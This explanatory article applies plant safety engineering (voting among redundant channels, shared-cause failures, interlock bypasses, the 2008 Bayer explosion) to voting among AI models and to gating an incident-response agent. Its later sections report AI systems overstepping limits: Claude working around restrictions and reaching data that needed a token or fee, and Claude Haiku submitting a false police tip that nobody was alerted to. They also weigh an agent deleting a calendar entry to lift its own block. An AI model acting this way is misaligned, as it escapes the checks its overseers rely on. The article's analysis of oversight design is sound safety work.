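In practice, some harmless slowdowns last longer. Suppose the agent starts out 60% sure that the disk is failing, and 80% of harmless slowdowns end within four minutes. If the database is still slow after that, the probability of a failing disk rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%. This is above the 85% setpoint, so the agent may fail over alone. The initial 60% is still the agent's own estimate, but the update relies on the shop's records of how long slowdowns last, so the agent doesn't have to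 get better at judging its own reliability.

The disk's process safety time still limits the wait. If the agent needs two minutes to notice the first slow response and the failover takes another two, a disk that can die ten minutes after that response leaves six minutes, enough for a four-minute delay. A disk that can die after seven minutes leaves only three, so the agent has to act or ask before it knows whether the slowdown would have passed.

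## Whether voting among several models reduces both errors

A second AI model can assess a slow database within seconds, so the shop could consult one even when a failing disk leaves no time to wait. Plants similarly use several instruments to check the same condition. In Ye's example of a safety function, three transmitters measure the same pressure, and the function trips when at least two of them read 48 bar or more.

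### How a plant counts votes

Engineers call such an arrangement MooN, or "M out of N", which trips when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. Ye's transmitters are therefore 2oo3. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* uses switches to explain the common arrangements. A current holds the valve open, and a switch signals a trip by opening.

- **1oo1:** There is one switch. If it sticks closed, the vessel has no protection, and if it opens by mistake, the plant stops.
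- **1oo2:** Two switches sit one after the other, so either can cut the current. The protection survives one stuck switch, but a false opening of either switch stops the plant.
- **2oo2:** Two switches sit side by side, so the current stops only when both open. One false opening does no harm, but one stuck switch disables the protection.
- **2oo3:** Three switches are wired so that any two can cut the current. The arrangement survives one fault of either kind.

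If k of n channels are enough to trip the plant in a real emergency, k false signals are also enough to trip it spuriously. To prevent a spurious trip, at least n − k + 1 channels must give no false signal. That means both channels in a 1oo2 system and at least two of the three in a 2oo3 system.

The protection can therefore tolerate n − k stuck channels and k − 1 false ones, which always add up to n − 1. With two channels, the designer can guard against one stuck channel or one false one, but needs a third channel to guard against both.

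### Shared causes

This counting works only if the channels fail independently. Three transmitters on the same pipe connection may all misread the pressure if the connection freezes. Engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures whose causes affect every channel at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and gives a typical β of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

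In Ye's formulas below, λ is again the rate of hidden dangerous failures in one channel, and T is the time between tests. Ye also uses s for the rate of false signals from one channel and R for the time needed to repair that channel.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Spurious trip rate (STR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT / 2 | s |
| 1oo2 | ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 | 2s |
| 2oo2 | λT | 2((1 − β)s)²R + βs |
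| 2oo3 | ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT / 2 | 6((1 − β)s)²R + βs |

The squared terms cover two channels that happen to fail independently in the same period. The terms that begin with β cover shared causes.

Suppose each transmitter signals falsely once in fifty years, so s is 0.02, and a repair takes 72 hours, or 0.0082 years. One transmitter causes 0.02 spurious trips a year and 1oo2 causes 0.04. If failures are independent, 2oo3 causes 6 × 0.02² × 0.0082, or about 0.00002 a year (one trip in 50,000 years). With a beta factor of 5%, the rate is about 0.001 a year (one trip in 1,000 years), and shared causes account for 98% of those trips. To reduce the rate further, the plant would have to separate the transmitters better instead of adding a fourth.

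Missed demands follow the same pattern. If one transmitter has a PFD of 0.01, 2oo3 voting reduces the PFD to 0.0004 when failures are independent and to about 0.0009 with a beta factor of 5%. Even with shared causes, then, spurious trips are about 20 times rarer with three transmitters than with one, and missed demands are about 12 times rarer.

Published comparisons can leave out the shared causes. Kenexis gives one device a PFD of 0.033 and an STR of 4.5 per million hours. For 1oo2, the figures are 0.0014 and 9.0, so the second device cuts missed demands by a factor of about 24 but doubles spurious trips. These figures match Ye's formulas with the beta factor (β) set to zero. With β at 5%, the PFD for 1oo2 would double to about 0.003.

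The beta factor may also differ between the two errors. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator, which can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. They warn that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β for dangerous failures may not suit spurious ones.

### Why models gain less than sensors

A plant gains so much from 2oo3 voting partly because false signals rarely overlap. After one transmitter fails, a second has to fail within the 72 hours before staff repair the first to cause a false trip. Three models judging the same alarm give their opinions together, so nobody can correct a wrong one before the vote. The calculation therefore has no repair time in it, only the chance that each model is wrong about a given alarm.

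Suppose each model mistakes a harmless alarm for a real one with probability f. If the errors are independent, a 2oo3 vote is wrong with probability

3f² × (1 − f) + f³

For f = 5%, that is about 0.7%. If half of each model's errors have a shared cause, all three are wrong together in 2.5% of harmless alarms. The remaining errors add about 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 2.7%.

The table extends this to misses, assuming that each model also misses 5% of real incidents.

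| Arrangement | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half shared | Misses, independent errors | Misses, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1oo2 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 2oo2 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| 2oo3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting reduces both kinds of error, but only by about half when the models share half their errors. If 1% of the shop's alarms are real, it would raise the share of interventions that are needed from 16% to 58% with independent errors, but only to 27% with half of them shared.

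An estimate for AI reviewers supports the assumption that half of their misses are shared. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to AI reviewers, using a finding that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, this implies a beta factor of about 0.46, far above the 0.01 to 0.10 for plant equipment.

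### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped for independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Leveson later argued that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system.

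Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more. A 28th program, already tested on several million cases, supplied the correct answers.

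Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million tests. If their errors had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once in two of the tests.

The students had made some of the same mistakes in reasoning. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults appeared at both universities.

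Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. They also cautioned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to others. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

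### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models learn from overlapping data, so we might expect them to share even more errors than students do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

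Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. The agreement figures can't be read directly as beta factors, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that the judges make errors on exactly the same comparisons.

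*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

where γ is the correlation between voters. Six leading judges, with an average correlation of 0.44, were worth about 1.9 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.42, three would be worth about 1.6. Even at 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten. The formula describes how much the share of votes varies from case to case, so it is a guide to the benefit of voting and does not give an error rate.

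*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

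Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The average model was right about 75% of the time, so the majority did much better than a model picked at random. The majority did worse than the best model partly because each weak model's vote counted as much as the best model's. A company that already knows which model is best should compare any vote with that model alone.

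Comparing models two at a time can still underestimate how often they all fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. That multiple is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. The underestimate matters most when any one model can raise the alarm, because no vote can detect an incident that every model misses.

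### Asking the same model again

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, code, mathematical solutions and the truth of answers. Asking one model three times is the simplest way to get three votes, but repeated votes by the same model were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three brought almost no improvement. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. Li and Hai estimate this figure for the models' underlying judgements instead of their yes-or-no votes, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.42 for judges.

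Their model also gives a lower limit for the error of a majority vote, however many models take part. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.6, the limit is about 1.7%, or about a third of a single model's error.

Voting can also make a model worse on particular cases. Suppose a model names the correct cause of an outage in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong cause in 50%. A single attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but in a vote among many attempts, the wrong cause almost always wins. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this pattern when two small models answered 198 hard science problems. Majority voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because accuracy improved a great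 deal on a few problems.

These models were weak for the task, and a model that is usually right would gain from voting on most problems. But an incident-response agent may be very good at routine outages and weak at one particular kind, as Claude was when a broken cache looked like extra traffic. Asking Claude three times would probably have produced the same recommendation to add servers.

### The vote itself can fail

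A plant's transmitters send their votes to a logic unit, which can also fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this possibility in a test of 2oo3 voting among GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model. The models read official web pages about nine chemicals and listed the hazard statements on those pages. A statement went into the final answer if at least two models had reported it.

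Each model read each page ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini failed 7 times and Qwen failed 30 times. Voting corrected 36 of these 37 failures, so it protected the user well against choosing a poor model. But using GPT-5-mini alone would have avoided all 37. Nine chemicals are too few to estimate how often these models fail together.

The one remaining failure came from the voting arrangement. A request to Gemini had failed because of a server error, so the program required the other two models to agree. Qwen omitted a hazard statement, so the final answer did too. The arrangement had changed from 2oo3 to 2oo2, which can't tolerate a miss by either model.

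Tunctürk and colleagues also calculate that if the program counting the votes failed in 5% of cases, the three models together would have little or no advantage over Gemini alone. A simple vote-counting program should fail far less often than that. The risk is greater when a fourth AI model reads the three opinions and decides the overall answer, because its mistakes affect every decision.

### What makes voters fail separately

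Voting can fail however many models take part if they all rely on the same source of information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) tested groups of three agents in which two had to approve an action. The table shows how often the group made an unsafe decision, with and without a fault that affected all three agents.

| Shared fault | Failure rate without the fault | Failure rate with the fault |
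|---|---|---|
| Wrong observation | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| Faulty tool | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Wrong intermediate conclusion | 1.3% | 94.0% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.2% | 82.2% |

The researchers introduced these faults deliberately, so the figures do not measure how often such faults occur. They do show that a majority vote gives almost no protection once a fault has reached every voter. The majority behind GitHub's 2018 failover had a similar weakness, because all its copies of Orchestrator were on the same side of the broken network link.

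The shop should therefore give the voting models different evidence. One could read the database's response times, a second the disk's error counters, and a third the results of test payments sent from outside the company. No model should receive another's conclusion before voting, because a plausible but wrong first diagnosis could lead them all to the same error. The drawback is that each model has less evidence and may make more errors of its own.

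Pairing a model with a simple rule can also help, even if the rule is crude. Suppose the rule calls for a failover on 20% of harmless alarms and the model on 5%. If their errors are independent and both must agree, they fail over on 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of harmless alarms. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of harmless alarms, with half their errors shared, fail over on 2.6%. The crude rule is more useful here than a second model because it fails for different reasons. That advantage disappears if the same event misleads both the rule and the model, such as a heavy accounting report that slows the database and makes it reject a payment.

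Like the simple gate outside the model, the rule can block a necessary failover, so the shop has to count those misses too.

Choosing models from different makers helps less than one might expect. In Chen's smaller test of 15 models, errors on mixed questions had a correlation of 0.53 within a maker's family and 0.46 between families. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no benefit, though it compared only 36 pairs of models. Pairs that shared their original training agreed on errors 42.0% of the time, and other pairs 43.9%. In the Colombian law test, the strongest models from different companies resembled each other more than some models from the same company did. Using different makers still helps when one company's service goes down or an update changes all of its models at once.

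Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The errors of a leading model and an openly available one had a correlation of 0.07 on the benchmark where those of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42. But voters whose errors were less correlated did not always produce the most accurate majority, because some of them were individually less accurate.

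*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for a way to choose a good pair of models before testing them on the task. Tieman and Markou collected ordinary answers from 38 models and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Answers that share many patterns compress well together. They then compared this measure with the models' shared errors on ten other benchmarks.

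Shared errors beyond chance were 48% lower in the most different pairs than in the most similar ones. A measure based on the meaning of the answers showed almost no difference. The compression measure needs only samples of text, so the shop could use it to make a shortlist. But even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs improves a vote.

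The most direct method is to run the candidate models on the shop's saved incidents and staged faults, and count the cases that they get wrong together. At a 5% error rate, each model would make only about five errors in 100 cases, so the shop would need many more cases for a useful estimate.

### When every machine looks faulty

Operators of large websites distrust some unanimous votes, even though unanimity is usually the most convincing result. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, regularly checks each server's health and stops sending traffic to those that fail. This has to happen quickly. In *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus*, a summary of advice by the AWS engineer David Yanacek, Cui points out that a broken server can attract extra requests because it rejects each one so fast that it looks less busy than the healthy servers.

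But if every server fails the check at once, the same response would take the whole site offline. So when all servers appear unhealthy, Route 53, the AWS service that directs users to servers, treats them all as healthy as a last resort and keeps sending traffic. According to AWS, its load balancers also send traffic to unhealthy servers once the number of healthy ones falls below a set limit. Engineers call this failing open.

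The beta factor explains why this is sensible. If each of ten servers is broken 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are broken at once is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If the checking system fails once in 10,000 checks, its failure is a much more likely explanation for ten bad results. A misconfigured check may reject servers that can still answer users. If the servers are all broken because they share a failed database, removing them from service won't repair the database.

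Amazon also tries to keep shared faults out of the fast checks. *Health Checks and Readiness* quotes the Builders' Library on how Amazon's teams usually limit these checks to problems on the server itself, such as a disk it can't write to. They leave checks of databases and other shared services to central systems that react more carefully. Otherwise, one slow database could make every server fail its check within seconds.

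An incident-response agent needs the same rule for restarts and failovers. If it concludes that all five of the shop's payment databases have failing disks, it should look for a fault in its monitoring and call an engineer instead of failing over all five. Li and Hai find a similar effect in votes among models. When models share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good.

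The rule doesn't suit every action. Ransomware can infect many machines within minutes, and an agent that ignored the alarms because there were so many would let the attack continue. Before isolating all the machines, the agent should check evidence that the first alarms did not use, such as whether files are changing.

### Choosing the arrangement for each action

Requiring a majority by default ignores how much loss each type of error causes. In Li and Hai's data, choosing the number of votes required according to those losses reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a majority, even when the calculation wrongly assumed that errors were independent. Accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to about 16%. A company that can't measure correlations between errors can therefore still get most of the benefit.

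In the database example, if each model makes each kind of error 5% of the time and half of those errors are shared, three models voting by majority fail over needlessly on 2.7% of harmless alarms and miss 2.7% of real incidents. Two models that must both agree fail over needlessly on 2.6% of harmless alarms but miss 7.4% of real incidents. If a needless failover costs $90,000 and a missed one costs $60,000, the pair is cheaper only when fewer than about 4% of alarms are real. When 1% are real, the pair's errors cost about 3% less, and the shop also saves the price of a third model.

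The two models will disagree on about 5% of alarms. If the shop sends those cases to an engineer, it has a 2oo3 vote in which the engineer is the third voter and has to answer only when the models disagree. This avoids many of the misses that 2oo2 alone would cause, as long as the engineer answers in time. The engineer would never see the errors the models share, because the models agree in those cases.

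A 1oo2 arrangement, in which either of two models can act, suits actions that do almost no harm when needless. With the same error rates, and 1% of alarms real, it does less harm overall than 2oo3 only if a missed intervention does roughly 3,800 times as much harm as a needless one. Isolating a laptop could qualify if a needless isolation costs $100 of an employee's work and a missed attack costs the company $500,000. The ratio for failing over a payments database is far lower.

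The shop can also use different arrangements at different stages of an incident. Either model may start an investigation, because a needless one wastes only computing time, but both must agree before a failover. The shop has to decide in advance what happens when one model is unavailable. If the remaining model may act alone, needless failovers rise to 5% of harmless alarms. If it may not, an outage at one AI company disables the automatic failover, and the agent should tell an engineer immediately.

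## Who may bypass a protection, and for how long

If one of the two voting models is unavailable, somebody may want to let the agent fail over on the other model's vote alone. Plant engineers would call this a bypass, because it temporarily disables part of the protection. Plants use bypasses routinely, and IEC 61511 sets rules for them because a bypassed function misses every demand.

### Why plants need bypasses

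To test the pressure transmitter on the gas vessel, a technician feeds it a pressure above 48 bar. Without a bypass, the inlet valve would close and the test would stop the plant. Replacing a faulty transmitter while the plant runs creates the same problem. Some functions also need a bypass at startup. A function that stops a pump when the flow is too low would prevent it from starting, because there is no flow until the pump runs.

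If a function spends a share b of its time in bypass, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) becomes

PFD = (1 − b) × PFD₀ + b

where PFD₀ is its value without bypasses. A four-hour test once a year adds only about 0.0005 to a PFD of 0.01. If the technician forgets to remove the bypass for 30 days, the PFD rises to about 0.09, barely good enough for the lowest safety integrity level. The formula assumes that demands arrive evenly, so it understates the risk of a bypass during startup, when accidents are more common.

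Spurious trips give operators a reason to use bypasses improperly. Each trip interrupts their work immediately, while a real demand may be years away. If demands come once in ten years on average, an operator who disables the protection has about a 90% chance of getting through the next year without a demand. If none comes, the plant runs more smoothly and the decision looks sensible.

### The rules in IEC 61511

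The standard first tells designers to minimise the need for bypasses. For example, a plant with three transmitters can test one while the other two protect the vessel. Where staff still need a bypass, IEC 61511 sets these conditions:

- A key or password protects the bypass switch from unauthorised use.
- The operator receives an alert that the bypass is active.
- Manual shutdown stays available.
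- The plant sets a maximum time for the bypass.
- The process keeps running only if a hazards analysis finds that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

A compensating measure is a substitute protection, such as an operator who watches a second pressure gauge and can close the valve by hand. This would work poorly on the gas vessel, because the pressure rises from 42 to 55 bar in 26 seconds and the valve takes 8 seconds to close, which leaves the operator 18 seconds to notice and react. The plant would have to either run at a lower pressure during the repair or stop.

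The edition of the standard reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards leaves it to safety planning and national regulations to determine who carries out its requirements, so each plant has to decide who may authorise a bypass.

### Bayer CropScience, August 2008

On 28 August 2008, staff at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a unit that made methomyl, a pesticide ingredient. They had just replaced its control system and a vessel called the residue treater. The details here come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

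The residue treater broke down leftover methomyl so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as fuel. Methomyl releases heat as it breaks down. In a large volume of solvent at 135°C, it breaks down quickly and the solvent absorbs the heat. If the vessel is too cold, methomyl accumulates, and the reaction can later run out of control. Automatic blocks, called interlocks, therefore kept the feed valve closed until the liquid was circulating and hot enough, and the pressure was low enough.

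The heater was too small. Operators told investigators that it reached only about 130°C. When the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short, some of them would bypass the temperature interlock and add methomyl, whose heat warmed it the rest of the way. This had worked before because the vessel already contained plenty of hot solvent.

This time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock as usual, and programmers had left the flow interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve to a nearly empty, unheated vessel. Because of faults elsewhere in the unit, the incoming liquid contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%.

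That evening the temperature began to climb. The operator thought the heater was working, but a closed valve was keeping steam out of it, and the heat came from the methomyl. When the pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., two workers went to check the vent. The vessel exploded eight minutes later. One worker died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six volunteer firefighters and two contractors received treatment for possible chemical exposure, and the authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

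The temperature interlock was correctly detecting that the solvent was too cold, and operators bypassed it because the plant could not bring the solvent to the required temperature. The unit's centrifuges are a closer example of spurious trips leading to a bypass. A faulty relay stopped them whenever operators ran both at once. They also tripped because they contained too much liquid, which was a real sign that methomyl was not crystallising and was passing on towards the residue treater. The operators thought the two problems were connected and bypassed the high-level trip, so they lost a warning of the fault that later helped to destroy the treater.

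Bayer had some of the safeguards that IEC 61511 requires. Operators did not have the password needed to bypass a safety interlock, and a screen showed each interlock's status. But supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome systems during startup. The procedures also called for laboratory samples, which might have served as a compensating measure. Four samples taken upstream showed too much methomyl, but the staff did not review the results.

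It is unclear how much Bayer's managers knew. The chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2009) told Congress that bypassing the interlocks was a longstanding practice known to managers and engineers, but the final report describes management as unaware that some operators did it. The two statements may refer to different levels of management. Either way, the supervisors who left their passwords logged in had made bypassing easy.

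The bypasses were one of several causes, since Bayer had also restarted the unit with untested equipment and poorly trained operators. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls the temperature and flow interlocks the most important protection against too much methomyl in the vessel. In its 2005 hazards analysis, Bayer had assumed that the temperature interlock would work and so concluded that the vessel needed no further protection. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended revising the procedures for temporary bypasses during startup. The Board recommended after the 2008 explosion that Bayer examine the risk of intentional bypassing in its hazards analyses.

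### Four bypasses for the database agent

The online shop will also need bypasses for its agent and for the gate that checks the agent's actions. The times in this table are examples that the shop would have to adjust.

| Bypass | Who authorises it | When it ends | What stands in for the protection | How staff can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the agent during planned work | The on-call engineer, at the request of whoever is doing the work | When the work ends, and after four hours at most | An engineer watches the payments and can fail over by hand | The payments dashboard shows the engineer's name and the end time |
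| Raise the agent's threshold after a restart | The on-call engineer | After ten minutes of normal response times, and after one hour at most | The agent asks in doubtful cases, and the simple health check keeps running | The dashboard shows the normal and temporary thresholds |
| Waive human approval in an emergency | The person leading the response | When the incident ends, and after 30 minutes at most | The gate still checks every failover, and an engineer watches the results | The agent posts every action in the incident channel |
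| Switch off a gate that interrupts too often | The gate's owner, who is not on the team it interrupts | After one hour | The agent may read and propose but not change anything | Every session shows a warning, and the owner gets a weekly count |

The shop's gate refuses any failover while the calendar lists planned work, so a calendar entry already acts as a bypass. If the shop works on the database for four hours every week and a disk fails twice a year, about one failure in 42 will fall within those hours, or one every 21 years. If somebody leaves an entry open for a month, the chance of a disk failing in that time is about 15%. Entries should therefore expire automatically, and the shop should restrict who can edit the calendar as carefully as a plant guards its bypass keys.

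Silencing should stop the agent from acting but not from investigating. An agent that keeps reading the measurements can warn the engineer if a disk fails during the work. The engineer also needs a way to fail over without going through the agent or the gate, just as a plant keeps its manual shutdown available.

After a restart, a database often responds slowly because it has not yet reloaded frequently used data into memory. The agent may mistake this for a failing disk. Suppose the shop raises the confidence the agent needs to act alone from 85% to 95%. If the agent is 90% sure and its confidence is accurate, asking costs the shop $14,000 on average and acting costs $9,000, so the higher threshold loses $5,000. But if the restart has made the agent overconfident, and it is right only 60% of the time when it is 90% sure, asking costs $9,500 and acting costs $36,000, so the higher threshold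 saves $26,500.

Bayer's heater is a reason to give the bypass a time limit as well as a condition for ending it. If the bypass ended only when response times returned to normal, and they never did, it would become permanent. If the database is still slow when the hour runs out, the shop should find out why instead of renewing the bypass.

An emergency waiver is for situations that the shop's specification did not foresee. The specification already covers the case in which nobody answers the agent's question, so that case needs no waiver. Suppose instead that a power fault damages disks at a company with 50 databases. If an engineer needs two minutes to review each failover, the last review finishes after 100 minutes.

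The person leading the response should first rule out a fault in the monitoring. The waiver should then cover only failovers to up-to-date standbys. Deletions should still need approval, because deleted data is no easier to recover in an emergency.

Needless stops can lead people to switch a gate off, which lets dangerous actions through. Suppose a gate like the one in Claude Code makes four needless stops a day, and one in a hundred annoys somebody enough to switch it off for a week. On average, the gate runs for 25 days and is then off for seven, so it is off 22% of the time. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions while running, it misses about 35% overall. If the bypass ends after an hour instead, the overall figure stays close to 17%.

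The limit helps only if people do not renew the bypass automatically. A weekly count of bypasses would show the gate's owner which rule people keep switching off. The owner can then correct the rule, the equivalent of installing a larger heater.

### What products and official guidance provide

Some products already apply parts of these rules. Amazon's agent, for example, uses temporary credentials, so its permission expires automatically. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user after repeated blocks, so the user can deal with a needless stop without switching off the whole gate.

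Customers need to take more care with other settings. A customer that moves Microsoft's Azure agent from Review to Autonomous mode should set a date to review the change. Every exemption from Defender's automatic containment should have a named owner and an end date, because an exemption may remain long after the reason for it is gone.

Official rules focus on stopping an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state. The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the requirement is still a useful comparison. Stopping an agent is the protective action if the agent is doing the damage, but it is a bypass if the agent is protecting the database, and somebody then has to take over the agent's job.

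### Whether an agent may lift its own restriction

In all four cases in the table, a person authorises the bypass. That rule is harder to justify when no person is available. Suppose the calendar still lists database work that finished an hour ago. The disk fails, the shop can't take payments, and the on-call engineer does not answer. The gate blocks the failover because of the calendar entry. The agent has read a message saying that the work is finished, and it can delete the entry.

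There is a good argument for letting the agent delete the entry. The restriction exists to prevent failovers during maintenance, and no maintenance is under way. Whoever wrote it did not foresee a forgotten entry, and following it costs the shop $750 a minute. A conscientious employee in the same position might delete the entry, save the payments and explain in the morning, and the shop would probably be grateful. Plants keep manual shutdown available because automatic systems can fail. At 3 a.m., the agent may be the only one able to act.

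But the agent's belief that the need is urgent comes from the same model the gate is meant to check. Suppose the gate blocks the agent 100 times, and five of those blocks are mistakes in real emergencies. If the agent recognises all five but also sees an emergency in ten of the other 95 cases, two-thirds of its exceptions will be wrong. With the shop's costs, exceptions are worthwhile only if at least 60% are right, so the agent could make no more than three such mistakes. An attacker who can fake an emergency would make this worse, because the same false evidence would both prompt the failover and remove the restriction.

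Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In some, Claude reached data that should have required an access token or a fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

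An obstacle to the task set off this behaviour, and such obstacles are much more common than emergencies. An agent with an emergency exception would have to distinguish "the shop is in danger" from "the gate is preventing me from finishing". Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show that Claude sometimes works around restrictions, but not how often an incident-response agent would do so.

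On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic lists the submission of sensitive forms separately from working around restrictions, so the tip is better evidence of a needless action than of a bypass.

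The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The spam filter limited the harm, but the people affected had received no alert that an AI system had acted. If the shop's agent deleted a calendar entry and failed over without sending an alert, engineers might start new work on the database believing the restriction was still in force.

Anthropic responded partly by placing external restrictions on Claude. Rijo reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The plant rule applies the same principle, allowing a process to keep running only with adequate compensating measures. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training, but better training would not make the gate independent if the agent could still switch it off.

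The Bayer operators used their bypass because they needed to recover solvent, which was running low, and feeding methomyl a few degrees early had worked before. But they did not know how concentrated the methomyl was. Similarly, an agent that deletes a calendar entry may not know something just as important, such as that a second team started work after the message it read was sent.

The conscientious employee also has advantages the agent lacks. The employee may be able to phone the other team, and colleagues know how that person has used discretion in the past. An employee's mistake is also usually confined to one company. A vendor may run the same agent at thousands of companies, so if the agent misunderstands what counts as an emergency, it could remove restrictions at many of them.

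The shop can handle most emergencies without giving the agent this power. The calendar entry can expire when the work is due to end. If the shop can't take payments for a minute, the health check can page a second engineer and a manager, and either can lift the restriction by phone. Meanwhile, the agent can collect evidence, prepare the failover and do anything it already has permission to do, such as asking customers to try again later.

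The shop could also decide that a complete loss of payments overrides the calendar. It would write that exception into the gate and test it beforehand, including on a network fault like GitHub's, where a failover during maintenance made things worse. The gate would apply the exception based on its own measurements, not on the agent's opinion that the case was urgent.

An agent should be free to ask for tighter limits on itself, but it should not impose them silently. If it stops trusting its own diagnoses and gives up its permission to fail over, the database loses a protection. This is also a bypass, so the agent has to alert an engineer who can take over.

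Sometimes the agent will be right and still have to wait. If it takes an hour to reach someone who can lift the restriction, the shop loses 3,000 payments, or $45,000, which is half the cost of one needless failover. A shop that can't accept such a loss can pay for a second engineer on call, who can also catch the agent's mistakes.
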